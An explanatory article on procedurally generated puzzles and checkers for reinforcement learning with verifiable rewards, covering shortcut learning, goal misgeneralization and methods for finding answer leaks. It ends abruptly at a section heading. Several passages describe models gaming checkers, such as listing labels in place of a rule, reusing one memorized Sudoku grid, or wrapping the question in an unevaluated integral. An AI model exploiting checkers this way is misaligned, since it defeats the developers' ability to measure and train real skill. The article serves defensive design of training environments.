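# Procedurally generated reasoning tasks as training data that resists shortcuts

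## Generated reasoning tasks and the shortcuts they are meant to prevent

Procedurally generated reasoning tasks are puzzles, games and symbolic problems that one program produces from random parameters and another program checks. Examples include sorting a random list of numbers and filling in a random Sudoku grid. Developers of large language models use these tasks for reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts similar to those that scored well become more likely.

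Part of the appeal is cost. According to *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026), building DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems for the same kind of training, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours. A finished generator keeps producing new problems as long as it runs. The other part is the hope that new problems will prevent shortcuts. A model trained on a fixed set of problems can memorize the answers or pick up superficial cues, and a stream of new problems ought to make both useless, so that only a general procedure earns reward. This hope is mostly justified for memorized answers, but superficial cues can keep working however many new problems the model sees, and so can answers that fool the checking program.

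### Rewards from a checking program

The name for this kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores responses with a second neural network that imitates human preferences. RLVR keeps the training objective but replaces that network with a deterministic function, which gives a fixed reward α for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for any other.

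In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model with this kind of simple signal. The model wrote 16 attempts, or rollouts, for each question. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the submitted code against test cases. Responses that put the reasoning between the right tags also earned a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward. During training, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

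The training algorithm gives each rollout the weight (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are computed from the rewards of all rollouts for the same question. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0. Each correct rollout then gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A correct answer reached by a lucky guess gets the same +1.73 as one reached by sound reasoning.

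An outcome reward depends only on the final answer and ignores the reasoning that led there. Process-based supervision judges the individual steps instead. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school word problems. One model learned from its own solutions, filtered only by whether the final answer was right, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. Human raters then read the traces (the written reasoning) behind correct answers and found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. The raters disagreed a good deal, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but both models sometimes reached right answers through wrong reasoning, which an outcome reward can't detect.

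### The parts of an environment

Generated tasks come in units called environments, which Zeng and colleagues define as triples, E = (I, P, R). The input template I is a prompt with blanks. The generator P is a program that takes a difficulty level d, an integer from 0 upward, and samples parameters p to fill the blanks. The checker R, which they call a verifier, is a program that turns the model's output into a number. Sampling p at level d gives one concrete instance, with its own prompt I_p and reward function R_p.

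In their sorting environment, the template contains an instruction to sort a list in ascending order. The generator creates a list of random numbers, with a length roughly proportional to 3 × 1.1^d. The checker sorts the same list with an ordinary program. An answer that it cannot parse as a list scores −1, and a list of the wrong length scores −0.5. Otherwise the score is (x/N)^10, where x is the number of positions, out of N, at which the answer matches the correct list. The exponent sharply reduces the score for near misses, so an answer with nine of ten positions right scores 0.35 and one with eight right scores 0.11.

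Sudoku shows that a checker does not need to be able to solve the problem. The generator starts from a complete valid grid, scrambles it in ways that keep it valid, such as relabeling the digits or swapping suitable rows, and then blanks out random cells. The checker tests the answer against the rules, so neither program solves a puzzle. It returns +1 if all the rules hold, 0 if any fails and −1 if it cannot read a grid of the right size. Because a puzzle made this way may have several solutions, the checker does not compare the answer with a stored one.

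For one environment at one difficulty level, training tries to maximize

J(θ) = E[ R_p(o) ], with p drawn from P at level d and o drawn from π_θ( · | I_p),

where π_θ is the model with parameters θ and o is its output. In words, J is the average reward over the instances that the generator can produce and the answers that the model writes to them. With many environments, Zeng and colleagues first draw an environment at random and then a level from a range that moves upward as the model improves.

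The generator and the checker fully define the task in J, which does not include a person's understanding of sorting or Sudoku. Any policy that scores well with the checker on the generated problems therefore counts as a good policy in training.

### Three ways to earn reward without the intended reasoning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that score well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but falls to chance when the shapes move, because it learned to rely on position. The paper distinguishes this from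 overfitting, where a rule fails even on new samples from the same source. For generated tasks, it is convenient to call both shortcuts and to add a third kind, which exists only because a program assigns the reward.

Memorizing instances is the crudest shortcut, and random generation prevents it. If the task is to sort ten digits, there are 10^10 possible lists, so a lookup table that stores the sorted form of one million of them covers 0.01%. It earns an average reward of 0.0001 if the generator draws lists uniformly and only exact answers count. A table that ignored the order of the digits would need only 92,378 entries, but to find the right entry the model would have to count how often each digit occurs, and writing the digits out according to those counts is already a sorting algorithm.

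This argument depends on there being many possible instances, which randomness alone does not guarantee. There are only 1,000 possible lists of three digits. At the lowest difficulty level of the Sudoku environment, the grids are at most 4 × 4, and only 288 completed grids of that size exist. A language model could memorize all of them. The protection is therefore weak at the low difficulty levels where training usually begins, and it grows as the difficulty rises.

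Generated puzzles can still contain statistical features that work as shortcuts. Suppose a generator of logic puzzles adds every rule that a proof needs, and as a side effect provable statements come with more rules than unprovable ones. A model that answers "provable" whenever the rule count exceeds some threshold will beat chance on fresh puzzles, because the same code generates them all. Generating more puzzles only makes the correlation easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that shortcut opportunities persist even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

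The generator in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) makes a statement unprovable by corrupting one axiom in its proof. It gives predicates and entities fresh random names to remove cues in the vocabulary. It also picks the corrupted axiom uniformly from the proof, randomizes the corruptions that flip a negation, and shuffles the order of the axioms and of the answer options, because a regular pattern in any of these could reveal the answer.

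A model can also exploit the checker, the other program in the environment. For example, a Sudoku checker might test rows, columns and subgrids but not whether the answer kept the printed clues. One memorized valid grid would then earn full reward on every puzzle of that size, however many the generator can make. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a real case in which models had to state a general rule for sorting trains into eastbound and westbound. They listed each train's label instead, and the checker accepted the lists. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains formally why training does not correct this. When a checker returns only 0 or 1, the objective J equals the probability that the checker accepts an answer, so a wrong answer that the checker accepts adds as much to J as a correct one.

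The million-entry lookup table therefore fails for a reason that doesn't apply to the rule-counting model or the model with one Sudoku grid. Random sampling can remove a statistical feature only if it varies that feature independently of the answer.

### From game levels to text puzzles

Researchers ran into the first two problems in video games, some years before anyone trained language models this way. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right. A number called the seed determines each level, so the researchers could control exactly how many levels an agent (the neural network that plays) trained on. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and, for comparison, trained one on levels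 drawn from 2^32 seeds, of which it saw about two million. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels played substantially worse on new levels than on old ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent trained on levels from the 2^32 seeds did best.

The follow-up was Procgen, a set of 16 such games, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the order of the levels, so that every episode began on level one and moved to the next level only after a success. Agents became competent on the first several levels, but tests on randomly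 chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

These results make a strong case against fixed problem sets, but the thresholds should not be applied to language models. They come from small networks that learned from screen images with no prior knowledge, while a language model already has a great deal of it.

CoinRun's coin also always lay at the right-hand end of the level, even across thousands of varied levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the usual levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. It had learned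 to go right, which in training was the same as getting the coin.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level did well with coins anywhere in the level. A maze game needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the goal, a piece of cheese, at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region step by step. The agent kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. The amount of variation needed seems to depend on the task, and these experiments don't provide a general rule for it.

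Language model training kept the generator, but a single written answer replaced the agent's long series of button presses, and a checker replaced the game engine. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library of more than 100 generators with checkers, covering tasks from algebra and graph problems to logic and common games. Three principles guide its design. A program must be able to verify every answer without human judgment. The space of possible solutions should be large, to favor general strategies over overfitting and make reward hacking harder. Adjustable parameters must control the difficulty.

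The library's parameters fall into three families. Difficulty parameters set the amount of work, such as the number of nodes in a graph, the degree of a polynomial or the length of a word. Structural parameters determine the type of problem, such as the number of dimensions, the types of constraint or the depth of a proof. Stylistic parameters change the presentation, such as variable names, number formats and the framing of the problem, and are meant to leave the difficulty unchanged.

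Stojanovski and colleagues write that generation "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two instances are identical. This is close to true when the instance space is large, but it cannot be true for the smallest settings, as the three-digit lists show. A large solution space protects against lucky guesses, since random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never sorts a list. It does not protect against loopholes in the checker. Varying the names and the framing removes those as cues, but a correlation between, say, proof depth and the right answer would remain under all three families of parameters unless the generator's author deliberately balanced it. The library's own list of limitations includes that its checkers may miss aspects of a solution that people care about.

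Collections of generated tasks have grown quickly since. RLVE, by Zeng and colleagues, has 400 hand-built environments, and *TRON* (2026) has 520 visual ones. *Reasoning Core* (2026) also uses generated tasks outside reinforcement learning, as text that a model learns to complete. Large-scale training usually combines puzzles with other kinds of tasks. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an RLVR stage with 21 environments, including mathematics, code, safety, puzzles and agent tasks, and reports that training on any single environment severely lowered scores on other benchmarks.

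### Four distances at which to test generalization

A model's high score on its training environments does not by itself show what it learned. Tests vary in their distance from the training data, and four distances are useful to distinguish.

1. New instances come from the same environment at the same difficulty levels, with parameters that the model has not met.
2. Harder instances come from the same environment at difficulty levels above those in training.
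3. Held-out environments are kinds of task that training left out altogether, each with its own template, generator and checker.
4. Outside benchmarks are tests that other people wrote for other purposes, such as mathematics competitions or programming problems.

Testing a model on new instances detects memorization but little else. The rule-counting model still passes because the new puzzles have the same surplus of rules, and so does any model that has learned to trick the checker. The test was enough to expose the Procgen agents trained on levels in a fixed order, but the CoinRun agents would have passed it if the coin had been at the end of every level.

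Harder instances can stop a statistical feature from predicting the answer if the feature shifts with size, but failure on them doesn't necessarily mean that a model relied on a shortcut. Stojanovski and colleagues found that the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell by 33.8% on graph problems and by 71.9% on code when they moved from easy to hard settings, and they suggest that models may be applying solution templates. They may be right, but accuracy would also fall steeply for a model that used exactly the right procedure and had a 1% chance of a slip at each step. It would complete ten steps without a slip 90% of the time and a hundred steps only 37% of the time.

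When a model is tested on held-out environments, exploiting a quirk of one training generator or checker doesn't help it unless the new ones share that quirk. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of their 400 environments at random and drew 50 problems from each, for a fixed test of 2,500 problems. Some held-out tasks are closer to the training set than others, though. Reasoning Gym's experiments separate new tasks in the same category, such as an unseen algebra task after training on algebra, from tasks in a different category, and only tasks in a different category differ much from the training tasks.

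Most developers ultimately care about outside benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues use six, covering competition mathematics, code generation and logical reasoning. Stojanovski and colleagues use GSM8K and MATH, two standard sets of mathematics problems. These benchmarks share no generator with the training data, so a gain on them cannot come from a quirk of a shared generator. It can still come from something other than better reasoning, such as more reliable formatting of the final answer.

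## Writing a generator whose surface features do not reveal the answer

Random sampling varies the instances, but it doesn't make the "yes" instances look like the "no" instances. A very small environment can show the problem.

There are three towns, A, B and C, and three possible one-way roads: A→B, B→C and A→C. The generator includes each road with probability 1/2, and the model must say whether C is reachable from A. The intended procedure is to start at A and follow the roads.

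The generator can produce eight maps, all equally likely. C is reachable on the four that contain A→C and on the one that contains only A→B and B→C, so a model that always answers "yes" is right 5/8 of the time. A model that answers "yes" whenever there are at least two roads is right 7/8 of the time without tracing any path. This rule fails only on the map whose single road is A→C, because all four maps with two or three roads have a route to C and the other three maps have none.

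Two other rules also score 7/8. "Yes if a road enters C" fails only on the map where B→C is the sole road, and "yes if there is a direct road from A to C" fails only on the map whose only roads are A→B and B→C. That second map is the only one where the answer depends on joining two roads, which is the skill the environment is meant to train.

### Matching on one feature can strengthen another

Matching the yes and no cases on the number of roads can make the generator worse at preventing shortcuts. Suppose it now produces only two maps, A→B, B→C (yes) and A→B, C→B (no), equally often. Both have two roads, so the count no longer helps predict the answer. But a road enters C only in the yes map, so the rule "yes if a road enters C" is now right every time, up from 7/8 of the time before the change.

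A safer method is to change the answer while keeping the number of roads at every town the same. For example, suppose six towns have the roads A→B, B→C, D→E and E→F, so C can be reached from A. Swapping the destinations of B→C and E→F gives A→B, B→F, D→E and E→C, and C can no longer be reached from A. Every town has as many roads in and out as before, and both maps consist of two chains of three towns. If the generator also shuffles the names, the maps differ only in whether A and C are on the same chain, and a model has to follow the roads through the middle town to find out.

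Keeping surface features from revealing the answer makes the tasks less varied. This generator makes only two-step routes on maps of two chains, and a model could become very good at those and nothing else.

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, ran into both difficulties with a larger version of the road problem. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to name the next step on a path from a start to a goal in a directed graph. One generator drew random edges. Most of its graphs required looking only one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them already had low accuracy when it had to look five steps ahead. A second generator made stars, in which several chains of equal length lead away from the start and the goal is at the end of one of them. A model trained on stars did reasonably well on graphs from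 a third, more careful generator, but less well on the random graphs.

The third generator first builds a path of a chosen length from start to goal, then adds competing branches that are at least as long. At that stage, the graphs still contained a shortcut, because the start was always the only vertex with no incoming edge and every other vertex had exactly one. Saparov and colleagues therefore attached a chain leading into the start, then added vertices with varying numbers of edges, so that a few vertices had many connections. A model trained on the resulting graphs was nearly perfect on graphs from all three generators.

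### SimpleLogic and the number of rules

Zhang, Li and colleagues had shown the same problem in logic puzzles two years earlier, in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). Each puzzle in their class, SimpleLogic, gives some facts ("Alice is tender"), some rules ("If tender, then homely") and a query ("Alice is homely?"). The answer is true if the query follows from the facts and rules, and false otherwise. A puzzle has 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules, and a proof at most six steps deep.

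The researchers trained BERT, an older language model that reads a text and outputs a label. They first proved that a BERT with n layers has weights that solve every SimpleLogic problem needing at most n − 2 steps of reasoning. With these weights, the first layer parses the text, and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining, which means marking a rule's conclusion as proved once all its conditions are. The researchers wrote out such weights for the standard-sized model, and it solved every problem needing up to 10 steps. So if a trained BERT failed, the cause could not be a lack of capacity.

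The choice of sampler turned out to matter a great deal. Drawing uniformly from all possible puzzles is useless, since over 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues wrote two samplers that spread the sizes more evenly, and both can produce every puzzle in the class:

- Rule-Priority (RP) draws the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, picks a query and computes its label by forward chaining.
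- Label-Priority (LP) first decides which adjectives are true and which are false, then draws random rules and facts consistent with that.

They trained one BERT on each, using 80,000 puzzles for every depth from 0 to 6, split into training, validation and test sets. They trained a third on a mixture and tested it on LP*, a slightly altered LP that tends to allow more proofs of the same statement. The accuracies below are in percent, with the training data before each arrow and the test data after it.

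| Depth | RP → RP | RP → LP | LP → LP | LP → RP | Mixture → mixture | Mixture → LP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
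| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

The model trained on LP fell from 99.9% to 53.0% at depth 2, barely better than chance. A model that had learned forward chaining would have scored about the same in every column, because forward chaining works the same way whichever sampler produced the puzzle. The third model, trained on a mixture of the samplers, was nearly perfect on that mixture but close to chance on the deepest LP* puzzles.

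Part of the explanation is the number of rules. Entailment is monotonic, meaning that adding facts or rules never makes a provable statement unprovable, so a random query is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. Likewise, an extra road can open a route but never close one. In the RP data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. This feature is hard to avoid because it comes from logic itself. Zhang and colleagues found it in RP, in LP and under uniform sampling, but the exact relation between rule count and answer differed, so a model that relies on that relation in one sample will make mistakes in another.

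To test whether BERT used the rule count, the researchers discarded puzzles until half of those remaining at each count up to 80 were true. They kept the balanced dataset the same size as the original, with the same overall distribution of counts. The model trained on ordinary RP data scored 88.3% on balanced puzzles at depth 6, against 95.5% on ordinary ones, so it had been using the count. A model trained on balanced data scored 68.1% on LP at depth 6, up from 57.3%. Removing this one feature raised accuracy by about 11 points but left most of the failure in place.

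Removing more features this way quickly increases the number of puzzles the sampler must draw. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature value are true, and p is above one half, the sampler must draw 0.5/(1 − p) puzzles for every one it keeps. Among RP puzzles with 15 facts, p is 0.908, which means about 5.5 draws. When Zhang and colleagues also kept the average rule length within a narrow range, p rose to 0.975, or 20 draws. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raised p to 0.991, or 55.6 draws. They conclude that removing all such features at once is not feasible. This seems right for their method, which samples at random and discards the surplus. Swapping the ends of two roads, however, discards nothing, because it builds each no case directly from a yes case.

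### How far this applies to current models

The correlation between rule count and answer is a property of the puzzles, so any model could use it, though a given model may not come to rely on it. BERT was poorly equipped to avoid relying on it because it had to answer in one pass through its layers, without writing out intermediate steps.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, give a reason to think this matters. They trained two-layer transformers, also without written reasoning, to identify which pairs of vertices in a random graph are connected. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs. But they almost never got a whole graph right when it consisted of two separate chains, or of two separate groups whose vertices were all linked to one another.

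Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers and nonnegative weights can find connections up to 3^L steps long, but no longer. Training on graphs within that limit favors the real algorithm. A connected pair beyond the limit can only favor the shortcut of guessing "connected" for vertices with many edges, because that guess still gets the answer right while the algorithm cannot find the connection. When the researchers trained an ordinary two-layer transformer only on graphs within the limit, it also handled the separate chains.

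Writing out the reasoning loosens this limit, because a model can do a little of the work in each line. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that training on written traces can teach a two-layer transformer depth-first search, which follows one path to a dead end and then backs up. It adds that large trained models appear to search in a more approximate, heuristic way. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) repeated the SimpleLogic experiment, and BERT failed again, scoring 75.0% on RP after training on LP. But one of the paper's proof-writing models did equally well whether trained on ordinary or balanced RP, which suggests that it made little use of the rule count.

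There is also some evidence from a language model. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* trained Qwen3-4B on generated logic problems, using reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, and then audited 1,768 rollouts with correct answers. A theorem prover checked the statements in each trace, about 50 on average, and 94.6% of them followed from the given facts. In 89.4% of the rollouts, the earlier statements entailed the final answer. This is very unlike guessing from a rule count. But the generator in that experiment had already made the rule count useless, so the audit doesn't show what the same model would have learned from RP.

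Size and pretraining alone do not stop a model from learning shortcuts. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter video model on 10,000 questions about the layout of rooms, generated from a benchmark's own templates. Its benchmark score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so nearly all the improvement was possible without the video. One pattern the model could learn without the video is that the answer to more than half of the benchmark's counting questions is "2".

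In reinforcement learning, a shortcut competes with the intended procedure for reward. If a model traces roads correctly 95% of the time, tracing earns more than the 7/8 that counting roads earns. On maps so large that tracing succeeds only 60% of the time, counting would earn more if it still worked as well. This reasoning suggests that a leak does the most damage on instances the model can't yet solve properly, which agrees with the result of Ye and colleagues. The SimpleLogic accuracies are probably a poor guide to how a current reasoning model would perform, but the puzzles would leak just as much if someone used them to train one.

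### Parameters that never vary

The number of rules in a puzzle correlates with the answer, so a model can use it as a shortcut. A generator can also leak the answer by keeping something constant. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained on CoinRun, where the coin was always in the same place, learned to go to that place rather than to the coin.

They name two conditions for this kind of failure. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to acquire real skill, and some proxy must match the goal in training but diverge from it later. Randomizing the obstacles provides the variety but doesn't change whether a proxy matches the goal in training.

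A feature that stays constant during training can be harder to notice than the position of a coin. In another of their games, an agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. The positions of the keys and chests varied across the training mazes, and only the ratio of their numbers stayed fixed, at two chests per key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half of the keys were useless.

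Constants of this kind also make test scores hard to interpret. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right and then moved the coin. The agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, often just because it was on the agent's way. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the trained agent did better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

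Text generators also have features that stay the same in every example. In the unfinished version of the graph generator by Saparov and colleagues, the start vertex was always the only one with no incoming edge, so a model could have found it without reading which vertex the prompt named as the start.

### Building wrong answers out of right ones

ScaleLogic, the generator in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, avoids much of this by construction. Each problem lists facts and rules about people such as Alice, then gives several statements, usually four, and asks for the only one that follows. The generator builds each problem in five steps.

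1. *It builds each proof backward.* For every candidate statement, the generator starts from the conclusion and invents premises from which it follows, then premises for those premises, until the proof has the chosen depth. The premises at the bottom become given facts. Depth is therefore a setting, whereas random rules rarely produce a deep proof by luck.

2. *It uses fresh predicates.* Each new premise gets a property that occurs nowhere else in any of the proofs. As a result, every statement has exactly one derivation. The settings with "or" and with rules about everyone need some extra bookkeeping. The properties later become random five-letter strings.

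3. *It matches the candidates.* All four statements start out with a complete proof of the same target depth, and all four proofs go into one shared list. The total number of rules can't distinguish the right candidate from the wrong ones, because they all belong to the same problem. This takes care of the main leak in SimpleLogic without discarding a single puzzle.

4. *It corrupts one axiom in each wrong candidate's proof.* An axiom is any given fact or rule. The generator leaves one proof intact and, in each of the others, picks an axiom uniformly at random and deletes it. If the logic includes "not", it may instead reverse one statement within the axiom. Since there was only one derivation, a single break is enough to make the conclusion unprovable.

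5. *It adds distractors.* Up to five extra rules connect to the existing material on one side at most. Some can fire but lead only to properties that no proof uses, and others need a premise that nobody can establish. They create false trails and leave the correct answer unchanged.

In a small example with two candidates, one proof runs "Alice is wumex; if wumex, then dobri; if dobri, then kelpa", and the other runs "Alice is norfi; if norfi, then sutaq; if sutaq, then bimol". The generator deletes "if norfi, then sutaq" and asks whether Alice is kelpa or bimol. Both words appear once, as the conclusion of a rule whose condition looks ordinary. To find the break, a solver has to look one step further back and notice that nothing now establishes "sutaq".

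If the generator always deleted the last rule, the wrong candidates would be exactly those that no rule concludes, and a model could find the answer without reasoning.

Choosing the deleted axiom uniformly weakens this shortcut but doesn't remove it. In the simplest setting, a proof of depth D has D rules and one fact, so the deleted axiom is the last rule with probability q = 1/(D + 1). With four candidates and no distractors, a model that rules out every candidate no rule concludes and guesses among the rest is right with probability (1 − q⁴) / (4(1 − q)). This is 47% at depth 1 and 28% at depth 8, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The shortcut therefore helps most on shallow problems, and the paper's standard training sets include every depth from 1 up to the target.

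Another regularity is that derivations are unique. Outside the distractors, a model working backward from a candidate almost never has to choose between two rules with the same conclusion. In ordinary reasoning there may be several possible proofs, some of which fail, and BERT broke down on LP* when Zhang and colleagues made alternative proofs more common. A model trained on ScaleLogic might have the same weakness even if it reasons faultlessly on ScaleLogic problems. The ScaleLogic paper justifies its shortcut controls by explaining how the problems are constructed, and does not report training a simple classifier to look for leaks.

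### Checks to run before training

The following checks need the generator and some computing time, but no trained reasoning model. Most take minutes or hours, much less than a training run.

1. **Score every single feature.** Generate a large sample, group it by one feature, such as the number of rules, and always give the most common answer in each group. The accuracy is Σ P(x) · max(P(yes | x), P(no | x)), with the sum over the feature's values x. For the road count it is 1/8 · 1 + 3/8 · 2/3 + 3/8 · 1 + 1/8 · 1 = 7/8. Include the length of the prompt and the position of the answer, and for graphs the numbers of edges at the start and the goal. If the task offers candidates, compute the features for each candidate separately.

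2. **Fit a cheap classifier on all the features together.** Features that are weak alone can be strong in combination, as the rising values of p in SimpleLogic show. Brown and colleagues use a random forest, which averages many decision trees and trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. It also reports which features it relied on. For their questions about the size of objects, it depended almost entirely on the average size of that category of object, so they could tell designers to drop categories such as dishwashers, which barely vary. Test the classifier on fresh instances, and treat its accuracy as a lower bound on what a stronger model could exploit.

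3. **Train a small language model on incomplete instances.** Remove something without which the problem is unsolvable, such as the facts in a logic puzzle, and see whether the model can learn to answer anyway. Brown and colleagues hid the images from a text-only model, and training raised its score by 17.9 points on one template-based benchmark and by 13.1 on another. It is not enough to prompt an untrained model with the incomplete instances. On the multiple-choice questions of two benchmarks, such a model scored about the same, 25.5 and 24.2, but training then added 13.6 points on the first and only 5.4 on the second.

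4. **List everything that stays constant.** Go through the code and write down each quantity that the generator never varies, including ratios and the order in which things appear. For each one, ask whether a model could use it in place of the intended goal, then vary it or accept the risk knowingly.

5. **Run a solver that stops early.** Let it look one or two steps ahead and guess when it finds nothing. If it does well, most instances are too shallow to teach the full procedure. On the road maps, a solver that checks only for a direct road scores 7/8.

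6. **Write a second sampler for the same task.** It should reach the same kinds of instances by another route, as LP does for RP. Fit the cheap classifier on one sampler and test it on the other. If its accuracy drops, it was using something specific to the first sampler. Add a few hand-built cases that defeat the obvious heuristics, such as two separate chains, and keep both sets for testing the trained model later.

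7. **Check the labels with independent software.** A mistake in the generator can make a "wrong" candidate provable. The ScaleLogic researchers gave 1,000 problems from every configuration to Z3, a standard logic solver, and it confirmed every label.

8. **Repeat the checks after each repair, with a control.** Matching the road count raised another rule from 7/8 to certainty, and only a second round of checks would reveal it. If the repair consists of deleting instances, compare it with deleting the same number at random. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of one benchmark's questions with filters aimed at predictable answers, and the gap between a fine-tuned model's scores with and without video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random deletion left it at 12.4 on average.

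## Writing a checker that rewards only the intended solution

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Both errors are easy to introduce by accident, but false positives are usually more dangerous because training can teach a model to produce the wrong answers that the checker accepts.

### Ways to score an answer

The simplest checker compares the model's answer with the one the generator stored. This works when there is exactly one right answer and one way to write it, as with the sum of two integers. It does not suit puzzles with several solutions. Stojanovski and colleagues mention two Reasoning Gym tasks with many correct answers, Rubik's Cube and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. If a puzzle has five solutions and the checker stores one of them, a model that always solves the puzzle but picks among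 the solutions at random earns the reward only 20% of the time.

When a puzzle can have more than one valid answer, the checker should test the answer against the rules. In one environment by Zeng and colleagues, the task is to find a Hamiltonian path, a route through a directed graph that visits every vertex exactly once. The generator shuffles the vertices and draws an edge from each one to the next, so at least one route exists. It then adds random edges, which may create others. The checker tests only that the answer contains every vertex once and that each step follows an edge, so it accepts every valid route.

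If the answer is a plan or a program, the checker can execute it. *Reasoning Core* runs the model's plans, compiles its proofs and tests its programs. This check is only as reliable as the simulator or the tests, since a program that passes three tests may fail a fourth.

Many checkers also give partial credit. The Hamiltonian path checker returns (x/(N − 1))^5, where N is the number of vertices and x is the number of steps that follow an edge. A route with one bad step scores 0.13 with 4 vertices and 0.76 with 20, so a single error lowers the score less in larger puzzles. In another of these environments, the answer is a count and the reward is (a/b)^10, where a is the smaller of the true and submitted counts and b is the larger. An estimate that is 1% off scores 0.90.

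Partial credit for inexact counts does less harm than it seems to, because the training algorithm compares rollouts for the same question. If one rollout out of 16 has the exact count and the other 15 earn 0.90, the exact one gets a weight of +3.87 and the others get −0.26. But when no rollout is exact, training favors better estimates, and the model may never learn to count.

Format rewards work through the same comparison. Suppose all 16 rollouts fail a hard Sudoku, and 4 of them score −1 instead of 0 because they are unreadable. The 12 readable ones get +0.58 each and the other 4 get −1.73 each, so the model learns about formatting from a puzzle it can't solve. This is useful early in training, provided that a well-formatted wrong answer always earns less than a right one.

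### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

The Sudoku checker can test a finished grid without solving the puzzle. Zeng and colleagues apply the same idea to integration, where checking an answer is also easier than finding one. Their generator builds a random function F(x), and SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, computes its derivative. The prompt shows only the derivative, and the model has to find a function that has it. For example, if F(x) is x·sin(x), the prompt shows sin(x) + x·cos(x).

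To check the answer, the program differentiates it and compares the result with the expression in the prompt. It also accepts x·sin(x) + 7, which a comparison with the stored F(x) would reject. Starting from F(x) also guarantees that an answer exists. A generator that picked the function to integrate at random might pick e^(−x²), whose integral has no formula in elementary functions.

The derivative test must also reject answers that contain an unevaluated integral. SymPy can represent an integral without computing it, and differentiating that object returns the original expression. A model could therefore pass by copying the question and putting an integral symbol in front of it.

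For some tasks, checking an answer requires solving the problem. To check a model's count of the permutations that satisfy a condition, the environment has to compute the count itself. It has the advantage of running a program while the model works by hand, but any bug in that program becomes a bug in the checker.

### A checker that accepted a list in place of a rule

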